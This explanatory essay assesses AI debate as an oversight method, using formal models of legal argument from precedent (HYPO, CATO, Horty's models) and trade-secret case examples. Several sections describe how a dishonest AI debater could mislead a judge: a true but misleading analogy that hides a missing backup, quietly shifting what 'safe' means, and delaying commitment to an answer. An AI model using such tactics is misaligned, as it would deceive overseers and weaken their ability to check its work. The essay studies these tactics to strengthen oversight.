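# Formal models of legal analogy and what they imply for AI debate as an oversight method

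## AI debate and legal argument from precedent

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. Many of the arguments debaters can make are comparisons, such as that a plan resembles one that worked or that a program resembles one that failed. Lawyers also argue this way when they cite past cases, and researchers in AI and law have built formal models of the practice since the 1980s. These models describe how a lawyer relies on a past case, how the other side answers, and when past decisions determine how a court must rule. Parts of them might make AI debate harder to abuse.

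Debate is one response to the problem of scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The problem already arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models in which people rate a model's outputs and training steers the model towards outputs they rate highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one that looks just as good, training teaches the model to sound truthful. The motivating example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) is an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. A reviewer could not check the project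 from the final write-up alone and would have to go back through the data, code and choice of statistical methods.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the basic protocol. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose errors in the other's case. Developers would train the debaters by having a model play against itself over many questions. Once training is over the system can simply answer, because the debates were there to supply the reward. (Some researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question and vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026)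 keeps those apart from debate before a judge, which is the kind at issue here.)

The case for debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, training will settle into a state where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as an empirical question to be tested separately for each setting.

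"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They don't discuss beaches or average temperatures, because each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case. A short exchange between strong debaters can therefore stand in for the huge number of exchanges they might have had.

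A counting problem gives an exact example of this reasoning. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge cannot count them. But Alice must also say how many lie below 500,000 and how many above, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those two figures is wrong as well. Bob points to the wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge who can only make quick checks can settle the problems in a class called NP after hearing a single proposed answer with its evidence. If the same judge hears a debate between perfect players, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most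 researchers believe is far larger. They offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach that limit.

The counting method works because Alice cannot revise her figures once Bob has chosen a half, and because the dispute ends with a fact the judge can verify. An argument by comparison may let a debater revise earlier claims, and it may never reach a fact the judge can verify.

Experimenters usually measure what the second debater contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer to the judge. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of training from human feedback. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and the judge could question the adviser but nobody else. A judge who fails to ask the right question may never learn the deciding fact, which an opposing debater would have a motive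 to volunteer. Experiments on whether debate helps in practice have given mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found gains for human judges but no comparable gains for weaker language models in most settings. A working debate protocol would also not make a system safe by itself. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats it as one part of a longer argument, which also assumes, among other things, that the system works in a low-stakes setting.

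### Precedents and distinctions

Suppose a gym member, Anna, broke her leg and asked the manager to refund the rest of her annual fee. Her contract had a no-refund clause, but the manager paid because she could no longer train. Now Ben has also broken a leg and asks for the same refund. He argues that he has the same injury and the same contract as Anna, and she got her money back. Anna's refund is a precedent, a decided case whose facts and outcome someone cites to support a decision in a new case. Ben's request is the current case.

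The manager might answer that Anna told the gym within a week, while Ben waited five months, during which the gym was full and turned new members away. In legal terms, the manager has distinguished Anna's case by naming a difference that weakens the argument for deciding the two alike. The manager can't use the no-refund clause to distinguish the cases, because Anna signed it too. Relying on it now would mean saying that her refund was a mistake.

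A gym manager may say that and start afresh, but courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States have much less freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, an earlier decision in these countries partly makes the law, and later courts must respect it even if they think it is wrong, unless they have the power to overrule it. A lower court cannot overrule a higher one, so it must either follow the higher court's decision or distinguish it. A court that distinguishes must keep the conditions in the earlier ruling and add to them, and the narrower ruling must still support the earlier result. The rule "Members who can no longer train get a refund if they tell the gym promptly" meets these requirements, since Anna would still get her money.

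A rule that gives refunds only to injured members with brown hair would too, if Anna's hair is brown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops an alternative to treating precedents as rules, in which a difference between cases counts only if it gives a better reason against the earlier result than the earlier facts did. Late notice plausibly gives such a reason, and hair colour does not. It is much harder to say in general which differences do, and a good deal of the formal work in AI and law is an attempt to do so.

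One reason to follow earlier decisions is that people in the same position deserve the same treatment. Another is that people plan around what courts have done before. The first reason gives little support to repeating errors. If Anna's refund was a mistake, refunding Ben treats them equally but repeats the mistake. This matters for AI debate, where the judge wants the correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a decision has practical authority when it helps to make the law, and theoretical authority when there is good reason to think it correct. A past answer to a factual question can have only theoretical authority.

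Three other terms recur in the legal literature. An analogy is an argument that what holds in one situation, or what was decided in it, should carry over to another because the two are alike in some respect. A defeasible argument justifies its conclusion for now, but new information can defeat it even if all its premises are true. A burden of proof is a party's duty to support a point adequately or lose on it.

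*Computational Models of Legal Argument*, a survey of the field by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, opens with a short dispute that illustrates defeasibility. John has bought a bicycle that a thief took from Mary. One speaker argues that John owns it because he bought it. This argument is reasonable until the other speaker points out that John paid €20, a price that suggests he did not buy in good faith. The first speaker objects that he paid €25. The second accepts the correction but maintains that the price still counts against John.

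### Two ways to mislead a judge

Suppose a hospital asks whether an AI agent may move its appointment records to a new database overnight, with no engineer watching. The first debater says, "The agent moved the billing records unsupervised last month and lost nothing. This job uses the same script and is no bigger." The second replies, "Appointments matter more to patients than bills do, so the hospital should be careful." The judge finds the reply vague and approves the plan. Neither debater mentions that the billing records had a backup and the appointment records have none.

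Here the judge has accepted a comparison that fails because of a fact neither debater mentioned. The protocol has trouble with this kind of failure because everything the first debater said was true. In the counting problem, a false total guarantees a false part, and Bob only has to point it out. In the hospital case, the second debater has no false statement to point out, so it has to notice the missing fact, introduce it and explain why it matters. The zero-sum reward motivates it to do this but doesn't ensure that it will succeed. The burden of proof makes the problem worse. As Michael and colleagues observe, the original design gets its power from treating one debater's failure to refute an argument as proof of the other's position. A bad analogy that survives a weak reply therefore looks stronger than before.

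The other failure can arise over the same job. The first debater says, "The script is safe." The second answers, "It deletes any record without a phone number." The first replies, "Safe means that no outsider can read the records during the move, and you have not shown that anyone can." The claim has changed from whether the records would survive to who can read them. A judge who misses the shift may well award the point to the first debater.

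This is a case of moving the goalposts, where a speaker who is challenged changes what a claim means, or the test said to decide the question, without saying so. Researchers who staged early debates between people saw this often enough that they changed their rules. An open correction is different because, as when the speaker in the bicycle dispute admitted having the wrong price, everyone can see which part of the argument has changed and which remains.

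Irving and colleagues anticipated the crude version, in which a debater openly changes her answer. If Alice had answered the case for Bali with "Wait, no…Hawaii!", they write, Bob should win, because Alice has abandoned Alaska. A judge can enforce that rule when the switch is as visible as a new destination, but a switch in the meaning of "safe" is harder to spot because the word stays the same.

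"AI Safety via Debate" tested the effect of making a debater commit to a claim in a simple game. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. One debater argued for the true digit, and the other tried to make the judge guess wrong. The honest debater won 88.9% of games when the dishonest one had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when any wrong guess counted as a win for the dishonest debater, which could then settle on a false digit during play. With four pixels, the honest debater's share fell further, from 85.2% to 59.7%. The dishonest debater clearly gained a lot from not having to commit to one digit. However, revealing pixels is very different from making arguments, and these debaters were search programs that could consult the judge freely while planning their moves.

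### Why look to law

A trial resembles a debate. Two adversaries argue before a court that did not witness the events and must decide from what they present. Irving and colleagues note that expert witnesses already explain technical matters to people with no knowledge of the field, and suggest that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates. Lawyers also have long practice in arguing over whether two cases are really alike, the skill that the hospital's judge needed.

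The resemblance has limits. Lawyers argue for the side that hired them, while the debaters in the original protocol choose their answers and may choose the same one. Many experiments assign the answers instead, so that one debater is always wrong. The adversarial trial also has serious critics, whose objections Michael and colleagues collect. Outcomes depend on the advocates' skill and tricks. American prosecutors have more money and better access to evidence than the defence. Parties hold evidence back to ambush each other, and the cost of a full trial pushes defendants into plea bargains.

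Some of these objections matter less for AI debate, because two copies of one model are equally skilled and a long debate is cheap to run, though a human judge must still find time to read it. The main alternative in law is the inquisitorial system, in which a neutral official leads the investigation. An AI in that role would already have to seek the truth, and debate is meant to solve the problem of producing such an AI. The remaining objection is that hearing two opposing accounts of the facts may not lead a judge to the truth. Michael and colleagues regard this as an open question, and the history of the courts does not settle it.

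Most of the formal models were built to generate or explain legal arguments. Helping a judge catch a debater who is trying to mislead is a different task, and using the models for it still needs testing. HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s, finds past cases that favour each side and constructs arguments and counterarguments from them. It leaves the user to choose which arguments to accept, as Bench-Capon and colleagues explain. In the hospital debate, a program like HYPO could have supplied the missing reply about the backup only if someone had already listed backups among the features that matter.

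## Citing and distinguishing a case: factors and the three-step exchange

HYPO compares cases by features that its builders listed in advance, as does CATO, a program that Vincent Aleven and Kevin Ashley built in the 1990s to teach law students to argue from cases. Both programs cover American trade secret law, in which a company (the plaintiff) claims that a competitor or former employee (the defendant) has taken valuable information. As Bench-Capon explains in *HYPO'S Legacy*, the plaintiff must show that the information had value, that the company made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and that the defendant either used it knowing it was confidential or obtained it by dubious means such as bribery. Defendants usually reply that the information was available from legitimate sources or that they developed it themselves.

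### Dimensions and factors

Everyday resemblance is a poor guide to which cases are alike in law. Bench-Capon describes a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, a lift, a coffee urn and a bottle of fizzy water as relevantly similar to a car because they were all dangerous without looking it. HYPO therefore compares cases along dimensions, which are legally relevant features that come in degrees. One dimension is how many outsiders the plaintiff told the secret. As Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006) explain in *Case-based reasoning and law*, a plaintiff who told nobody has the strongest position, and each further disclosure weakens the claim, other things being equal.

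HYPO had 13 dimensions and 33 cases. Only a few dimensions were true scales. Security measures had eight levels, while a non-competition agreement either existed or did not. Bribery had a single value, because paying a bribe hurts a defendant's case but not paying one does not help it.

CATO replaced dimensions with factors. Each factor is a relevant fact pattern that is either present or absent and always favours the same side. There are 26 factors, numbered F1 to F27 with no F9. For example, F6 (the plaintiff took security measures) favours the plaintiff, and F10 (the plaintiff told outsiders the secret) favours the defendant. A precedent consists of a set of factors and the side that won, and the current case is a set of factors with no winner yet.

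This makes cases easy to compare but leaves the parties less to argue about. HYPO's users can argue about how many disclosures are too many, but in CATO, F10 covers any disclosure to outsiders, so a plaintiff who told five people gets the same entry as one who told 6,000. Bench-Capon points out that the analyst who enters the case has already decided where a feature stops helping one side and starts helping the other, so the parties never argue about it. CATO leaves factor ascription, the step of deciding whether the facts of a case amount to a given factor, entirely to people.

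### The three steps

In *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain*, Aleven and Ashley (1995) work through *Motorola*, a dispute they treat as undecided. The plaintiff and defendant each have one helpful precedent, *Aries* and *Eaton* respectively.

| Factor | Favours | *Motorola* (current case) | *Aries* (plaintiff won) | *Eaton* (defendant won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2: defendant bribed plaintiff's employees to switch jobs | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No |
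| F4: defendant agreed not to disclose the information | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F5: the agreement did not specify what was secret | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |
| F6: plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F10: plaintiff told outsiders | Defendant | Yes | No | No |
| F16: anyone could learn the information by taking the product apart | Defendant | No | No | Yes |
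| F17: defendant developed the information independently | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |
| F18: the two products were identical | Plaintiff | No | Yes | No |
| F20: competitors knew the information | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |

The exchange begins when one side cites a precedent. The plaintiff in *Motorola* cites *Aries* and argues that a nondisclosure agreement and security measures were enough to win there, so they should be enough here. A side can only cite a precedent that had the outcome it wants and shares at least one factor with the current case. The shared factor can favour either side, since a plaintiff may well want to cite a case that another plaintiff won despite the same weakness.

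One citable precedent is better, or more "on point", than another if it shares with the current case everything the other shares and something more. *Aries* shares F4 and F6 with *Motorola*, while *Eaton* shares those and also F5, F17 and F20, so *Eaton* is more on point. Sharing more features is not enough. In an example of Bench-Capon's, one precedent shares three dimensions with the current case and another shares two, but neither is more on point because at least one of the two is not among the three. The rule therefore leaves many pairs of precedents unranked, although nobody has to decide how many weak resemblances add up to a strong one.

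In the second step, the defendant can distinguish *Aries* by pointing out that the products were identical in *Aries* but not in *Motorola*, and that the *Motorola* plaintiff has four weaknesses (F5, F10, F17 and F20) that the *Aries* plaintiff did not have. The defendant can also cite a counterexample, which is a precedent that went the opposite way and is at least as on point as the one cited. *Eaton* easily meets both conditions. HYPO recommends citing a most on-point case that has no such counterexample, so *Aries* was a risky choice.

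The plaintiff then rebuts by distinguishing *Eaton*. A competitor could have discovered the information in *Eaton* by taking the product apart, but this was not possible in *Motorola*. Only the *Motorola* defendant bribed employees. The plaintiff may also stress ways the current case is stronger than a precedent that a plaintiff won, or cite a case to show that a weakness is not fatal.

With dimensions, the parties can also argue about amounts. *Compare and Contrast, A Test of Expertise* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) gives an example in which HYPO generates both sides' arguments in a case about Crown Industries, which had disclosed its design for hydraulic power packs to five outsiders. The defendant cites *Midland-Ross*, where the plaintiff lost after disclosing secrets. Crown replies that the *Midland-Ross* plaintiff told 100 outsiders, and that the plaintiff in *Data General* won after telling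 6,000. The defendant answers that the people told in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret, while nobody had agreed to that in Crown's case.

HYPO then proposes a hypothetical in which Crown's outsiders had also promised confidentiality. *Data General* would then be more on point than *Midland-Ross*, and Crown's position would be much stronger. The program finds such hypotheticals by looking for dimensions that almost apply, where the case meets some of the conditions but not all. The user can then see which missing fact would most change the argument. HYPO's choice of precedent was also sensible, since the court that decided the real Crown case relied on *Midland-Ross* too, though one match is weak evidence.

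### Which differences count

Not every difference between two cases is a distinction. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turned CATO's method into a set of formal definitions so that they could test language models on it. On their definition a factor is a distinction if it meets either of these conditions:

- The precedent has the factor, the current case lacks it, and it favours the side that won the precedent.
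- The current case has the factor, the precedent lacks it, and it favours the side that lost the precedent.

In symbols, let *P* be the precedent's factors and *C* the current case's factors. Let *w* be the side that won the precedent, and *s(f)* the side that factor *f* favours. Then *f* is a distinction if *f* ∈ *P*, *f* ∉ *C* and *s(f)* = *w*, or if *f* ∈ *C*, *f* ∉ *P* and *s(f)* ≠ *w*. (The sentence beside the formula in the paper calls the second condition a "weakness" for the precedent's loser. The formula is right, and the factor is a strength for that side.)

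Tony Mason invented a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade and disclosed the recipe to a sales agent of the Jack Daniel's distillery during negotiations. The distillery then marketed the drink without paying him. In *Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations* (Desai and Ashley, 2002), Mason's lawyer cites *Boeing*, which the plaintiff won. Seven factors appear in one case and not the other, but the distillery can use only four of them to distinguish *Boeing*. Boeing had a nondisclosure agreement with the defendant (F4), had restricted what outsiders could do with its information (F12), and could show that the defendant used restricted materials (F14). Mason had none of these. A competitor could also work out Mason's recipe from the drink itself (F16), which was not true of Boeing's information.

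The other three differences help Mason. His was the only tavern making the drink (F15), the distillery's version was identical (F18), and Boeing had told outsiders its secrets (F10) while Mason had not. A lawyer for the distillery who pointed out that the drinks were identical would help Mason, because if Boeing won without that advantage, Mason should win more easily with it. According to Desai and Ashley, law students often make this mistake because they find facts that differ and forget to ask which side the difference favours.

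The missing backup in the hospital debate meets the definition, because only the billing job had a backup and having one favours letting the agent work unsupervised. If the appointments job were smaller than the billing job, that would also be a difference, but the debater arguing against the plan could not use it.

### Explaining a distinction away

A distinction may still not matter much. In both *Eaton* and *Motorola*, competitors already knew the information. Students who used CATO in 1995 argued that in such an industry it hardly matters whether someone could also learn it by taking the product apart, which was the reverse-engineering point in *Eaton*. CATO could not have made this argument, because at that stage it had no usable record of what its factors meant or why they mattered.

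By 1997 CATO had a factor hierarchy that supplied some of this knowledge. The hierarchy has factors at the bottom, more general concerns above them, such as whether the defendant had notice that the information was confidential, and CATO's five legal issues at the top, such as whether a confidential relationship existed. An upward link means that a factor is evidence for or against the concern above it, depending on which side the factor favours. Each link is strong or weak.

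The hierarchy adds two moves to those already in HYPO. A party can downplay a distinction by finding another fact that supports the same concern. The opponent can emphasise the distinction by showing that there is no such fact. Zhang and colleagues make this exact with several definitions:

- **Strong and weak paths.** The path from a factor up to a concern is strong if every link on it is strong. A single weak link makes the whole path weak.
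- **Blocking.** A factor's support for a concern is blocked if its path is weak and the same case contains a factor for the other side with a strong path to that concern.
- **Effective support.** A factor gives effective support to a concern if its path is strong, or if its path is weak and nothing blocks it.
- **Downplaying.** A party can downplay a distinction if the case that lacks the factor has a different factor, favouring the same side, that gives effective support to a concern above the distinction.
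- **Emphasising.** A party can emphasise a distinction if the case that lacks the factor has nothing on that side giving effective support to a concern above it.
- **Significant distinction.** A distinction is significant if a party can emphasise it and nobody can downplay it.

The formal definitions of downplaying and emphasising cover only a factor that the precedent has and the current case lacks. The wording above also covers a factor that the current case has and the precedent lacks, as do Zhang and colleagues' instructions to the models. In an example in their appendix, the substitute comes from the case that already has the factor. That can't be right, because a second fact in the same case can't make up for what the other case lacks.

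A factor usually has several concerns above it, so a party may be able to emphasise a distinction at one concern while the opponent downplays it at another. The two moves can't both succeed at the same concern, because a substitute either exists there or doesn't. A distinction is significant if and only if there is no substitute at any concern that the factor effectively supports.

The plaintiff in *Motorola* distinguished *Eaton* on two grounds. Assume for now that all the relevant links are strong. The first ground is that reverse engineering was possible in *Eaton* (F16) but not in *Motorola*. F16 matters because it suggests that the information was available outside the plaintiff's business. The defendant looks for a substitute in *Motorola* and finds that competitors already knew the information (F20). CATO links both factors to the same concern, that the information is known or available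 outside the business. The defendant can therefore downplay the distinction, and it is not significant.

The second ground is the bribe (F2), which supports the concern that the defendant used questionable means. This time the case lacking the factor is *Eaton*, so the defendant must find something there that also suggests questionable means. The only factors favouring the *Eaton* plaintiff are the nondisclosure agreement and the security measures. These show that the plaintiff tried to protect the information but don't show how the defendant got it. Bench-Capon's table of factors and issues likewise separates them, listing the bribe under improper means and the other two under secrecy and confidential relationships. Because the defendant has no substitute for the bribe, the plaintiff can emphasise it, and the distinction is significant.

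The answer could change if the links had different strengths. Suppose the link from bribery to questionable means were weak, and independent development (F17), which is present in *Motorola*, had a strong link against that concern. F17 would then block the support from the bribe. Under the instructions Zhang and colleagues gave the models, a party can emphasise a distinction only if it gives effective support, so the bribe would no longer count at this concern. This is reasonable as law, because hiring away a rival's staff looks less suspicious if the defendant did its own research. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997) describes a similar safeguard in CATO, which blocks interpretations that other factors strongly contradict. Still, the result depends on the strength labels someone chose when building the hierarchy.

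The defendant also has a reply that none of these rules covers. The students in 1995 read in a summary of *Motorola* that the employees had received "substantial salaries and bonuses" when they changed jobs. They argued that this was an ordinary way to attract skilled workers, not a bribe. If a court agreed, F2 would no longer apply to the case and the plaintiff would have no significant distinction left. The outcome of the dispute would have depended on factor ascription, which CATO leaves to people.

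It is also unclear how general a concern can be and still be a fair basis for comparison. In one of the problems that Zhang and colleagues set, the current case had identical products (F18) and the precedent did not, but the precedent's defendant had used invasive techniques to get the information (F22). These two factors support different concerns, which are connected only through the top-level issue of improper means. The program that produced the correct answers accepted F22 as a substitute and treated F18 as not significant. Under a stricter rule that Bench-Capon describes for CATO, F18 would be significant, because the substitute must sit directly under the same concern as the missing factor.

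The stricter rule looks better here. Identical products suggest that the defendant used the information, and invasive techniques suggest how the defendant obtained it, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In AI debate the looser rule would be easy to abuse. A debater defending the hospital plan could say that engineers had tested the script on sample data, and that this serves the same purpose as a backup because both make the job safer. At that level of generality, almost any precaution could replace any other. But the test can't replace a backup if the concern is whether the hospital could recover lost records.

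### Did CATO teach people to argue?

Aleven and Ashley built CATO for the classroom, so most of the evidence about it concerns law students. In their 1995 study, seven first-semester students worked with CATO under the guidance of a human tutor, and ten had ordinary classroom teaching on the same material. On the argument questions in the final test, the CATO group averaged 41% and the classroom group 46%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The graders also marked answers that CATO had written, without knowing where they came from, and gave them 78%, which was higher than any student's score. Aleven and Ashley concede that CATO's answers may have scored highly partly because they were better organised, or even because they were printed.

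Aleven and Ashley (1997), in *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, tested a later version of CATO for three weeks in a first-year legal writing course, comparing it with small groups taught by an experienced instructor. Both groups improved by similar amounts on basic skills, but the CATO students did worse when they had to write a full legal memo. CATO's own answers were among the best in the class on the skills test but below average on the memo. Aleven, in *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, concludes that students should face the full complexity of a problem from the start, instead of learning the moves one at a time. A debate judge might similarly know what a distinction is but miss the important one in a long exchange.

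Desai and Ashley tested whether facing an opponent helps students learn. One version of CATO explained students' mistakes to them, and another put them in a simulated courtroom where opposing counsel exploited the mistakes. The courtroom group did significantly better on only one of six questions, averaging 6.4 out of 10 compared with 2 for the explanation group. That question asked students to apply what they had learned to copyright law. The result is encouraging but fragile, because only 22 of the 45 students who began provided usable final results, including just seven of the 23 in the explanation group.

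### Arguments without a verdict

Like HYPO, CATO argues either side of a case and names no winner. This was deliberate. Ashley and Rissland write that in reasoning from cases "there seldom is one right answer", and that a program's recommendations should always be treated as alternatives. HYPO can indicate that one side has the stronger argument, for example when only that side has a most on-point precedent. Rissland and colleagues note that CATO can describe the same precedent differently depending on which side it is arguing for, which takes it further from naming a winner. In *Motorola* the defendant seems to be ahead, with a more on-point precedent and only one significant distinction to address, but neither program can decide the case.

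This is a limitation for AI debate, because a program that gave the second debater in the hospital case the reply about the backup would just as readily help the first debater explain the backup away.

Bench-Capon reports that researchers have since adapted both programs to predict outcomes and tested them on 184 trade-secret cases. The HYPO version gave no answer in 50 cases and was right in about 93% of the rest. The CATO version gave no answer in 22 and was right in roughly 77% of all 184. People had already assigned the factors to these cases. A companion program that tried to find the factors in written case summaries did noticeably worse, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in identifying the factors before cases are compared.

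Roth (2003), in *Case-based reasoning in the law*, distinguishes between research on the possible moves when comparing cases and research on the conclusions that follow. HYPO and CATO belong to the research on moves. They show what each side can say about *Aries* and *Eaton*, but a court also needs to know whether either precedent leaves it free to decide *Motorola* as it thinks best.

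## When past cases force a decision

Neither *Aries* nor *Eaton* settles *Motorola*, because whichever side a court prefers, it can distinguish the other side's precedent.

In 2011, the philosopher John Horty proposed two models of when earlier decisions leave a court no choice. The result model compares all the factors of the earlier case and the new one. The reason model also considers the reason the earlier court gave for its decision. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* (2021) restates both models so that anyone can apply them by comparing lists of factors.

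### The result model

Under the result model, a precedent forces a decision when nobody can distinguish it. The current case must have every factor that favoured the precedent's winner, and it must have no factor for the other side that the precedent lacked. As before, *P* and *C* are the factors of the precedent and the current case, and *w* is the side that won the precedent. Let *l* be the side that lost it, and write *P*(*w*) for the factors in *P* that favour *w*. The precedent forces a decision for *w* if

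*P*(*w*) ⊆ *C*(*w*) and *C*(*l*) ⊆ *P*(*l*),

where ⊆ means "is contained in".

Past cases force a decision through a fortiori ("with stronger reason") reasoning. If a plaintiff won with certain strengths and weaknesses, a later plaintiff with all of those strengths and no additional weaknesses should win too. The model never weighs one factor against another, because it reaches a conclusion only when no difference between the cases weakens the side that won the earlier one.

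Prakken's example has six factors, two precedents and a new case.

| Factor | Favours | c1 (plaintiff won) | c2 (defendant won) | New case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived: defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No |
| Bribed: defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measures: plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | No | Yes |
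| Obtainable elsewhere: the information was available from other sources | Defendant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reverse-engineerable: anyone could learn it by taking the product apart | Defendant | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosed: plaintiff told outsiders | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The plaintiff in the new case wants to rely on c1. But the c1 plaintiff was deceived and the new one was not, and the product in the new case is reverse-engineerable while the one in c1 was not. Prakken calls these the relevant differences between the cases, here {deceived, reverse-engineerable}. The defendant wants to rely on c2. But the information in c2 was obtainable elsewhere, which helped the defendant and is not true in the new case, and the new plaintiff took security measures while the c2 plaintiff did not. The relevant differences here are {measures, obtainable elsewhere}. The bribe is not one of them, because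 the defendant won c2 despite a bribe. Neither set is empty, so neither precedent forces a decision.

A court cannot break the tie by following the closer precedent unless it counts or weighs the differences between cases, and the model does neither. Prakken proves that when two precedents for opposite sides both differ from the current case, neither set of relevant differences can contain the other. The proof shows that the sets cannot even overlap. Anything that makes the current case weaker than c1 for the plaintiff helps the defendant, so it cannot also make the case weaker than c2 for the defendant.

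Six factors give 64 possible cases. Under the result model, c1 forces a decision in eight of them and c2 in four, so courts can decide the other 52 either way.

### The reason model

Courts usually explain their decisions, and common-law lawyers regard the reason for a decision as binding in a way that the judge's other remarks are not. The reason model therefore adds a third item to each precedent: the set *R* of factors that the court treated as enough to outweigh everything on the other side. *R* can be any part of *P*(*w*). The precedent then forces a decision for *w* if

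*R* ⊆ *C*(*w*) and *C*(*l*) ⊆ *P*(*l*).

Suppose the court in c1 gave deception alone as its reason. A later plaintiff was also deceived and had also told outsiders, and no other factor applies. The court must decide for the plaintiff, because the stated reason applies again and the only factor favoring the defendant, disclosure to outsiders, was already present in c1. Under the result model, the court would be free to decide either way, because the c1 plaintiff had taken security measures and this one had not.

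The argument for holding the court to c1 is that each decision ranks reasons. In c1 the court ranked deception above disclosure and outside availability together, and so above either of them alone. The later court could decide for the defendant only on the basis of disclosure, and it would then be ranking disclosure above deception. Horty calls a case base consistent if its decisions never rank the same two reasons in opposite orders. A decision is forced if every decision for the other side would make a consistent case base inconsistent.

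Testing every possible ranking would take a long time, but Prakken's Proposition 1 gives a shortcut. For a consistent case base, a decision for one side is forced exactly when at least one precedent won by that side has no relevant differences from the current case. (In the reason model, a factor missing from the current case counts as a relevant difference only if it belonged to the precedent's stated reason.)

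The proof has two halves. Suppose a precedent for one side has no relevant differences from the new case. Everything the other side could now cite was present in that precedent, and the reason that outweighed it is present again, so deciding for the other side would reverse the earlier ranking. Now suppose every precedent for the first side has at least one relevant difference. The court can then decide for the other side and give all of that side's factors as the reason. This would contradict a precedent only if the precedent contained all those factors and its winning reason applied again. Such a precedent would have no relevant differences, which contradicts the assumption.

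This makes disputes about forced decisions short. Someone who claims that a decision is forced needs to produce one precedent, and an opponent can answer by naming one relevant difference. The test might suit AI debate for this reason. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* presents a program that checks whether a case base forces an outcome and whether the case base is consistent, and applies it to several datasets.

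Precedent c1 forces a decision in 16 of the 64 possible cases, instead of 8, when deception is the court's whole reason. The reason model and the result model agree when a court's reason includes every factor in the winner's favour. Horty (2025), in the book *The Logic of Precedent*, therefore treats the result model as a special case of the reason model and renames it the a fortiori model.

### Distinguishing as a change of rule

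Lawyers more often describe precedents as rules, which a later court may narrow if every earlier case would still be decided the same way. On this view, c1 set the rule that a plaintiff wins if the defendant deceived them. Suppose the next plaintiff was also deceived, but the product is reverse-engineerable. The court may decide for the defendant and add the exception "unless the product is reverse-engineerable", because the product in c1 was not reverse-engineerable and the c1 plaintiff would still win. The court could not add "unless the plaintiff told outsiders", because the c1 plaintiff had told outsiders and would now lose.

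Horty showed in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that this account and the account based on ranking reasons permit the same decisions. Horty prefers to think of courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons. In the example, the court that distinguished c1 has ranked reverse engineering above deception, and later courts must respect that ranking as well as the one from c1.

But a court can also narrow a rule by adding a condition that the earlier winner met. Recall the plaintiff who was deceived and told outsiders but took no security measures. A court that wants to decide for the defendant could say that the rule from c1 protects deceived plaintiffs only if they also took security measures. The c1 plaintiff took them and would still win, so the change passes the test of preserving past outcomes, but it lets the court reach a decision that the reason model forbids. To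 keep the two accounts equivalent, the exception must rest on a reason for the other side that is present in the new case and was not already outweighed in the old one.

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, calls this second method restrictive reinterpretation and notes that real courts use it. An English legal doctrine once protected employers from liability when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided this doctrine by reading the earlier cases as applying only when the two employees were engaged in the same activity.

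Mullins illustrates the method with an airline that refused to carry a passenger's dog. The dog posed a hygiene risk, but it was an assistance animal on a leash. The court held that the refusal was discriminatory because the dog was an assistance animal. The next passenger has an assistance dog that is not on a leash. Under the reason model, the court must rule against the airline again. If the court reinterprets the precedent as depending on both facts, it may decide either way.

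Distinguishing adds to the ranking of reasons, while reinterpretation removes from it. If courts can reinterpret without limit, they can expand every stated reason until it includes all the factors in the winner's favour, and then the reason model gives the same answers as the result model. Reinterpretation can go no further, because even a court that confines a precedent to its facts must follow it when no fact distinguishes the new case.

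Horty classifies reinterpreting a precedent as overruling it. Mullins calls it a constrained form of overruling, since the precedent's facts and outcome survive, and suggests that a court's stated reason limits later courts only informally, through how courts have received it in other cases. This is a large concession, because the stated reason is what distinguishes the reason model from the result model. If debaters were free to reinterpret precedents, a judge could rely only on the result model's weaker guarantees.

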